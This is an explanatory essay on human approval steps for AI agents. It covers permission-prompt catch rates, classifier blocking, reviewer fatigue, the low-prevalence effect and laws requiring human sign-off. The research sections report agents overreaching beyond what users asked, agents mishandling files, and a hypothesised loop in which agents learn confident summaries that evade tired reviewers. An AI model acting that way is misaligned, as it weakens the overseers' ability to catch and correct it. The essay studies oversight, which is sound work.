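The catch rate of 13.6% in the payment examples comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

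Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like approval fatigue, though some of it may reflect which testers were left, since those who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If a company got its developers back to the early rate by cutting the number of prompts, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

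After 50 prompts, the testers refused dangerous commands so rarely that the danger may hardly have affected their decisions. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all permission prompts in Claude Code. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, they were by then only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so this is a guess.

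People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some people would catch many more than others. If one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, a company could do much better by choosing its approvers carefully. But if every tester reads about one prompt in seven, choosing different people wouldn't help.

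### How far can we trust the 13.6%?

The testers were paid to work in a disposable environment on projects that weren't their own. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to recognise. The true rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower.

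Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It makes the classifier, paid for the study, and published the figures in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The post gives totals but doesn't list the commands, and the comparison depends on which commands were tested. A classifier that looks for destructive commands will do well if the test commands are obviously destructive. This matters more for the 89% than for the 13.6%, because the choice of commands can't readily explain why the testers did poorly on obvious cases.

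Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures show that manual approval lets some serious harm through in real work, but they don't show what share.

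### Why do people approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans?

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex. The 39% is for the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, so users of the same product can still say no quite often.

Plans deserve refusal more often than prompts do, so the contrast doesn't show that users examine plans well and prompts badly. A user may reject a plan because it is too ambitious, is based on a misunderstanding of the task or uses the wrong library. These flaws aren't dangerous, and rejecting the plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. A prompt usually covers one small step in work the user has already asked for, such as running the tests. If 40% of plans needed changes and 1% of prompts were bad, a perfect reviewer would reject 40% of the plans and approve 99% of the prompts.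 Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. And 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and the same could be true of these rules.

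### Rare targets are easy to miss

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If the effect also holds for approvals, the catch rate *s* falls as the base rate *p* falls, and an approver who does well in a test full of bad requests may do much worse at work.

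*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards. In one of the medical studies, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the images appeared in their clinical work. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancers were common, according to the trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. This comparison is more relevant to approval steps than the laboratory one with students, because the reviewers were experts and the stakes in the clinic were real.

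How often people find a target also depends on how rare that kind of target is. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* draws on millions of searches by people looking for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a finance manager who corrects wrong amounts every week could still miss the one invoice a year with a criminal's bank details. The weekly corrections would make the manager look attentive, but would only show that the manager catches wrong amounts.

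*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) disputed the explanation. It found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that in many of the misses they had noticed the target but had already pressed the key for "absent". When people could correct their last response, they caught these mistakes. If most bad approvals were slips of this kind, a short delay with a cancel button would fix them.

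Slips probably explain only part of the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help in later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Pressing the wrong key also seems unlikely to explain why specialists missed almost a third of the cancers.

Part of the effect may be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose that 80% of bad payment requests and 5% of good ones have some odd feature, such as a new bank account. If half of all requests are bad, 94% of those with the odd feature are bad. If one request in 1,000 is bad, only 1.6% of those with the odd feature are bad, and the manager would have to look into about 63 of them to find a bad one. A manager who approves every request with the odd feature without checking is right more than 98% of the time.

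That policy is still a mistake if bad payments are expensive. At $10 per telephone call, checking 63 payments costs $630, which is worthwhile if it prevents a $50,000 loss. But 62 of the 63 calls turn out to be unnecessary, so a manager who learns from experience will tend to stop calling.

Fewer bad requests are still better, even if the approver misses a larger share of them. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of displays that contained a target fell fifty-fold, from 50% to 1%. The share of all displays in which people missed a target fell only about twelve-fold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. A company that improves its agent will therefore let fewer bad requests through, but it shouldn't expect its approvers to catch the same share of them as before.

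### Does a second person help?

Organisations often respond to missed errors by adding a second approver. Wolfe and colleagues tested this by having two people search together, and detection did not improve. Of the seven changes they tried to reduce misses, only one improved detection, which was to mix in short bursts of trials with many targets and tell people how they had done. It also made people raise more false alarms.

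*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, among people who label data for AI systems. Pooling several people's judgements reduced the errors in most conditions. But in one experiment where targets made up 10% of the cases, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more judgements did not reduce the misses.

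Suppose three approvers each catch 40% of bad requests, independently of one another. If the majority decides, they catch about 35%, which is worse than one approver alone. If any one of them can block the request, they catch about 78%, though fewer if they rely on one another or see the same incomplete description. If the request needs only one approval, as with release reviewers on GitHub, the other approvers add little protection, because one careless approval lets a bad request through.

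### Experiments with people who review agents

Experiments in 2026 tested people directly on the work of agents, and most found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

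This average combines very different results for different actions. Only four of the 34 participants stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, whereas 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Many probably thought the call was helpful. Yan counted an action as bad if the task didn't require it, so participants might still defend some of these "misses" after thinking about them. Approvals of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would be harder to defend.

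In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the best of four prompt designs quoted the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. With that design, participants stopped 75.8% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 45% and 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. With only 20 people in each group, part of the gain over a plain chronological log could be due to chance. But the gap between the best and worst designs suggests that people often approve unsafe requests for lack of information rather than attention.

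Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that the checks missed, or 39%.

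In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't use its approvers' confidence to find out whether they are catching problems. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better, because they gave themselves higher ratings on the tasks where they caught the fault. They also spent nearly twice as long on those tasks, although some of that time presumably went into fixing the fault.

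Physicians have similar trouble with AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The messages contained planted errors, and the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of them.

| Study | What people reviewed | Share that was bad | Share of bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
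| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Actions in office tasks | Half | 45% to 75.8%, depending on the prompt |
| Yan | Actions by a personal assistant | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code written by an agent | One third had hidden faults, one third visible ones | 39% of hidden faults |
| Anthropic | Shell commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |

The catch rate was lowest in the study where bad requests were rarest, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But the studies also differ in the people, the tasks, the time available and the definition of a bad request, and none varied the share of bad requests while keeping everything else the same. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is due to rarity. The table does show that an organisation shouldn't apply a catch rate from an experiment where half of the requests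 are bad to a workflow where one in 1,000 is.

### Can people catch more if they review less?

If each approval uses up some attention, an organisation might catch more bad requests by sending fewer requests for approval. Turan (2026) simulated this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

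Turan ran the model on 125 actions that he had labeled himself. With a reviewer who stays fresh for 25 reviews, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. The guard then missed some dangerous actions, but the reviewer was less tired for the others. With a reviewer who stays fresh for 50 reviews, sending every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, and the best setting, sending 72% of actions, let 22% through.

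This result comes from a model with an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. Turan says it follows directly from that assumption, and he proposes a study with human reviewers to measure the curve. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% at the start. And 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, but usually almost every request is good.

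Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of whether asking less often helps. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, ten of them bad, and a developer catches 17% of the bad ones among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the developer sees all 200 requests in random order, they catch 0.8 bad requests on average. If they see only 50 requests picked at random, they catch about 0.4. Asking less often therefore reduces the number caught unless a filter picks out the risky requests. If the filter puts eight of the ten bad requests among the 50, the developer catches about 1.4 on average. The filter has to find about half of the bad requests to match the result of showing all 200.

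Fewer prompts can help, but the benefit depends on the filter. The benefit is small here because even the rested developer misses most of the bad requests the filter finds.

Yan's experiment gives another reason to doubt that people will take more care over each decision simply because there are fewer of them. A second group of participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. They mostly chose "ask", and then saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. But when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw 18 prompts. Including actions that their rules blocked or approved automatically, about 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead. The comparison is imperfect because some of this group joined after random assignment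 had ended, and a session of about eleven minutes leaves little time for fatigue.

Turan's model leaves out people who stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and so never saw the bad request. The paper attributes this choice largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

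We can't estimate how often this happens from public reports, since people rarely post about a request they refused or an automatic approval that did no harm. But the reports do suggest a problem that a test of catch rates wouldn't measure. An approver who gets too many requests may give each one less attention or turn the step off.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The problem may also grow over months or years, beyond a single session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which pointed out that people lose practice at a task once a machine does it, and are then least ready to step in when the machine fails.

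Mitchell and colleagues add that someone using agents has to get the work done and supervise it at the same time, relying on information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. They also note that a developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it, and a new one may never acquire it. Finally, they describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would then be even harder to oversee.

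This position paper has stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others. Much of that evidence comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, or tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about how training could go wrong.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports one step in the argument, that skill helps people catch faults. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If skill matters that much, people who lost it would catch far fewer faults. But participants who used agents more were no better or worse at catching faults than the others.

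Evidence from real projects is also mixed. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, and tried to determine whether the agents had improved or the reviewers had become habituated. If the agents were improving, approvals should rise with the date, whereas habituation should make them rise with the number of reviews a person has done. Approvals followed the number of reviews much more closely, but the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer's count also rises with the date. Reviewers also differed, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

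Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still changing. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. These are fair reasons to think the task is hard, but they don't rule out that people could learn it.

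Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of this improvement, and the effect of seeing a failure may not last long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Most approvers are in a worse position than either group because they see long runs of good requests and may never find out when they approve a bad one.

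## Which laws require the approval itself?

If an approval step rarely catches errors, that may be a good reason to replace it, but some laws require a person to approve the action anyway. Many other laws that people cite in defence of approval steps don't require them.

The legal duties fall into three kinds. An *approval duty* requires a specific person to perform a specific act, such as signing or confirming, before something else may happen. An *oversight duty* requires that people be able to supervise a system effectively, but not that they approve each case. A *result duty* requires an outcome, such as payments that stay within what management has authorised, and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it.

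A law's wording usually shows which kind of duty it contains. An approval duty specifies who must approve what, and when, normally before the action takes effect. Words such as "each" or "no penalty unless" usually rule out a general authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a class of actions. Words such as "appropriate", "effective" and "reasonable" suggest an oversight duty or a result duty. The clearest sign that a law requires the approval itself is that a correct decision becomes unlawful merely because nobody approved it.

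### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which are mostly systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, or as safety components of regulated products. Its fifth paragraph requires human approval for remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

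Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to recognise banned visitors. Two employees have to check each match before anyone turns the visitor away. Even if they have confirmed every match for five years, they still have to check the next one. The stadium can't replace one of them with a second algorithm or instruct staff to accept every match above a certain score.

The duty has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force therefore needs to find a law that supports the exception before relying on it. According to the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

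The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after they start. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The duty doesn't cover the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the offence.

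### A supervisor must approve a tax penalty

Section 6751(b) of the US tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the "immediate supervisor" of the person who determined it has personally approved it in writing. Without that approval, the taxpayer escapes the penalty even if they plainly deserved it.

Courts require very little evidence of how the supervisor reached the decision. The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty* cites the Tax Court's ruling in *Tribune Media* (2020), which required only a writing showing the supervisor's intent to approve. In *Belair Woods* (2020), the same court declined to make the IRS show how thorough the supervisor's review was. The Treasury's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires no signature or particular words, so a one-line email can be enough.

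Courts have argued much more about when the approval must happen. According to The Tax Adviser's *Supervisory approval of penalties*, the Tax Court in *Graev* (2017) required approval no later than the date of the notice of deficiency, the formal letter that tells a taxpayer what they owe. In *Laidlaw's Harley Davidson Sales v. CIR* (2022), an examiner had sent a letter threatening a penalty, with 30 days to object, before the supervisor approved the penalty. Judge Bea wrote for a majority of the appeals court that this was lawful because the supervisor still had discretion over the penalty when approving it.

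Judge Berzon dissented. She thought a supervisor had to approve the penalty before the letter went out, while approval could still be meaningful, because Congress wanted to stop junior staff from using unapproved penalties as a "bargaining chip". On her view, approval is useful partly because it deters examiners from making threats they can't justify, and it could do so even if supervisors never refused anything. If approval comes after the letter, a taxpayer may give in before a supervisor sees the threat.

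The Treasury took the majority's side. Commenters on its proposed rules had asked for earlier deadlines to prevent this kind of bargaining. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Treasury replied that those deadlines had no basis in the statute's text and that three appeals courts had rejected the reasoning behind them. If the Tax Court can't review a penalty before assessment, the supervisor may approve it at any time until then. The IRS can therefore comply fully with the law without providing much of the protection that Berzon thought Congress intended.

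The statute doesn't require approval for late-filing or late-payment penalties, or for any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019) explains how the Tax Court applied this exception in *Walquist v. Commissioner*. A couple had left income off their 2014 tax return, and an IRS program detected the omission by comparing documents. When they didn't reply to its letter, the program issued a notice of deficiency with a penalty. According to Midpage, no human examiner reviewed the penalty. The court held that nobody had to approve it.

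A second person has to approve a penalty that an examiner determines, but nobody has to approve one that a program determines. This exception makes sense if approval is meant to restrain examiners, since a program that applies a formula doesn't bargain, but less sense if approval is meant to catch mistakes, because the program can also be wrong. Under the Treasury's regulation, the exception ends if the taxpayer disputes the penalty and an examiner considers the response before assessment, but taxpayers who never reply don't get that protection.

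The court in *Walquist* relied on the penalty being mathematical, both in whether it applied and in its rate of 20%, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty*. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that replacing the employee who prepares a decision with an AI agent always removes the duty to have someone approve it. The court did not consider an agent that reads a taxpayer's letters and judges whether the taxpayer was careless, which is quite different from applying a formula. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, has argued on the Taxpayer Advocate Service website that penalties for negligence should always need a supervisor's approval.

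### Advertisements, medicines and health insurance

FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, requires under Rule 2210 that a registered principal, a supervisor with a particular licence, approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. A message counts as one if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, with some exceptions. If an agent drafts a newsletter for 5,000 clients, a principal has to approve it, even if they approved the last 200 without changing a word.

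For messages to institutional investors, such as banks and insurers, the same rule requires written procedures suited to the firm. These procedures can allow some messages to be used without prior review if the firm trains its staff and checks whether they comply. The firm must therefore get the newsletter approved, but its duty for a message to a pension fund is closer to oversight. A firm that assumes FINRA always requires principal approval might keep many approvals that the rule doesn't require.

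EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires every medicines manufacturer to have a Qualified Person, an expert with prescribed training and experience. This person must certify in a register that each production batch meets the legal requirements and the terms of the product's licence. The manufacturer can't release a batch for sale without this certification, even if it passes every test.

EU manufacturing guidelines let the Qualified Person rely on colleagues' checks and the company's quality system instead of doing the underlying work themselves. Regulators can also let a manufacturer replace some tests of the finished product with measurements taken during production. Automation can therefore change nearly all the work that leads up to the certificate, but the Qualified Person must still sign it. American manufacturing rules, by contrast, have let automated equipment take over part of a second person's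 check.

Some US states allow only clinicians to refuse coverage for medical treatment. In California, only a physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or reduce a requested treatment as medically unnecessary. A law in force since 2025 makes clear that insurers can't leave that decision to an AI tool. Since July 2026, an insurer's medical director in Arizona has had to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement rather than relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

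These duties cover denials but not approvals. An insurer can let software approve a hip replacement, but it needs a clinician to refuse one. The clinician may see only the cases the software recommends denying, and a record without disagreements would then mean that the clinician had agreed to every denial. Such a record should worry a regulator more than a record of 4,000 approved supplier payments, since each mistaken agreement may deprive a patient of treatment. *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, from PYMNTS, also describes a separate California law that concerns care rather than insurance coverage and stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

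### Firing decisions in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations about people, such as a tool that rates warehouse workers' productivity. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely "solely" on such a tool to discipline or fire an employee. That rule doesn't specify what a person has to do.

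If the employer relies "primarily" on the tool, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the tool's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

This is a demanding approval duty. If the tool recommends firing a worker for low productivity, a manager who only clicks "Approve" has not corroborated anything. The manager might instead check the shift records and find that the worker's scanner was broken for two weeks.

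The employer must also notify the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the tool and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the tool's output. If someone shows in a legal dispute that the employer used such a tool for the decision, the employer must prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the tool or followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of the review may therefore lose even if a manager did one.

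The law doesn't define "primarily", and the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts litigation over the word. An employer could claim that the tool was only one of several factors and that nobody had to corroborate its output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer could easily afford, though public prosecutors can also ask for injunctions and punitive damages. Employers and unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

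SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't require a recruiter who confirms an agent's ranking of job applicants to corroborate the ranking. Other laws, including data-protection rules on automated decisions, may apply. California's governor vetoed an earlier, broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

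| Rule | Who must act | On what | When | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people, separately | Each remote biometric identification | Before any action based on it | The organisation may not act on the match |
| US tax code, section 6751(b) | The examiner's immediate supervisor | Each penalty outside the exceptions | Before assessment at the latest | The IRS may not assess the penalty |
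| FINRA Rule 2210 | A registered principal | Each retail communication, with exceptions | Before first use | The firm breaks the rule, even if the text is accurate |
| Directive 2001/83/EC | A Qualified Person | Each batch of a medicine | Before release for sale | The manufacturer may not release the batch |
| California and Arizona coverage laws | A clinician | Each denial based on medical necessity | Before the denial | The insurer may not deny coverage |
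| California SB 947 | A human reviewer | Each firing or disciplinary decision based primarily on software | Before the employer uses the output | The employer may not use the output |

A general authorisation cannot replace the approval itself under any of these rules. FINRA's rule comes closest to allowing this, because a firm can reuse a text that a principal has approved.

### Effective oversight under the AI Act

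The rest of Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it to carry out, or do both.

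Under the fourth paragraph, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply as appropriate and proportionate.

The list doesn't include approving each output. Regular checks and the power to change a ranking might be enough for a system that ranks applications for a training course. But if a system decides who loses a benefit tomorrow, approval before the decision might be the only effective measure, because reversing a mistake next month may come too late. The organisation would then need an approval step, but only because it reduces the risk. If a test showed that the approvers missed most bad decisions, that would be a reason to change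 the step. By contrast, two people must confirm a biometric match whatever the results of such a test.

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. These general duties do not require a deployer to approve each case.

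But deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which can make an approval step compulsory. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources and activities, but only to implement the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions for a benefits system require a caseworker to confirm every recommendation, the deployer can choose the caseworkers and their hours but probably can't drop the confirmation. The deployer therefore has to read the instructions as well as the Act before removing a step from a high-risk system.

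Under Article 25, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act's definition includes unplanned changes that affect whether the system meets requirements such as human oversight under Article 14. Switching off an approval step that the provider built into the software could well count, depending on how much the system's oversight relied on it.

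These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The two-person check on biometric matches is also delayed until December 2027.

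Systems in use before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company might therefore run an old recruitment system for years without these duties, then acquire them by significantly redesigning it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for regulated products where other EU law gives at least equivalent protection.

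The European Commission has a mandate to write guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply, which could clarify when a person must approve each case. So far it has published *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which covers the narrower question of which systems count as high-risk. In it, the Commission promises later guidelines on the duties themselves. These would help deployers, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

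Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding human oversight, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). In employment, a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies significantly on its output. Human involvement can support an exemption on other grounds, for example by showing that the system performs only a narrow procedural task.

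### General and specific authorisation

Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the US Securities Exchange Act imposes a result duty on companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. They must maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A specific authorisation covers one transaction, such as buying a particular building. A general authorisation covers a class of transactions, such as sales to any customer within a credit limit, or reordering stock whenever it falls below 500 units.

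The word "or" in the statute lets management authorise transactions by setting rules in advance. The statute doesn't name an approver or require anyone to look at a transaction before it happens. It defines reasonable assurance as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, so a company can weigh the cost of a control against its benefit.

Management still couldn't meet this duty by telling an agent to pay whatever it thinks the company owes. That might be a general authorisation in form, but nobody could tell whether a payment stayed within it, so it is unlikely to satisfy a prudent official. The statute also requires controls over access to the company's assets. If management authorises payments of up to $10,000 but the agent's bank login allows payments of $1 million, the company isn't enforcing its limit.

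### What the law requires for the 4,000 payments

A private company that pays 4,000 supplier invoices a year has none of the approval duties in the table, because the payments aren't biometric matches, tax penalties, advertisements, batches of medicine, coverage denials or firing decisions. If the company's shares trade in the United States, the Exchange Act applies, but it allows general authorisation. Management could let the agent pay any invoice under $10,000 that matches an order and a delivery record and goes to a verified account, and require specific approval for the rest. The company would still have to check the law where it operates, its contracts and what its auditors rely on.

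The AI Act is also unlikely to require the manager's approval, because paying suppliers isn't one of its listed high-risk uses. But the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider's documents consistently exclude high-risk uses. Hogan Lovells warns that this could bring companies that use such systems, including agents, under the rules. Even then, the company would have to oversee the system, but it would need to approve each payment only if the provider's instructions required it or no other measure was effective.

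The answer would change if the agent's records led a Californian company to fire the clerk who entered the invoices. From July 2027, a person would have to corroborate the agent's assessment if the company relied primarily on it, even though nobody had to approve the payments.

The answer would also change if the payer were a US federal agency. Federal law lets executive agencies pay out money only on vouchers certified by the agency head or an authorised certifying officer, so an agency would have to keep the certification even after 4,000 clean vouchers. The officer is personally liable for improper payments, with some exceptions. But Congress lets agencies check smaller vouchers by statistical sampling, and an officer who relies on such a sample in good faith isn't liable for errors in vouchers that nobody examined.

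## Does an approval given without real review satisfy the law?

A one-line email may be enough to approve a tax penalty, but data-protection law is stricter about decisions that seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. In the UK, the EU and California, whether such a decision counts as automated depends on what the person in the workflow did, and it still counts as automated if they only clicked "Approve".

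These laws impose extra duties, and in the EU some prohibitions, when nobody has really reviewed a decision, but they don't generally require a person to approve it. An organisation that relies on token approvals may therefore have duties it doesn't know about.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

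The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things the person should do or have. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting a job applicant and a recruiter has to confirm. The recruiter should assess the recommendation while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the recommendation.

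An approval step can fail any of these criteria while looking normal in the log. If the agent emails the applicant before the recruiter sees the case, the review comes too late. If a manager has told the recruiter never to depart from the ranking, the recruiter has a working "Reject" button but no real authority to use it. A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 out of 100 can't consider the facts that produced it.

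The ICO wants the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. It says ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 applications, the 900 rejections are still automated. Sampling may work well for quality control, but it doesn't change how the law classifies the cases outside the sample. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision either.

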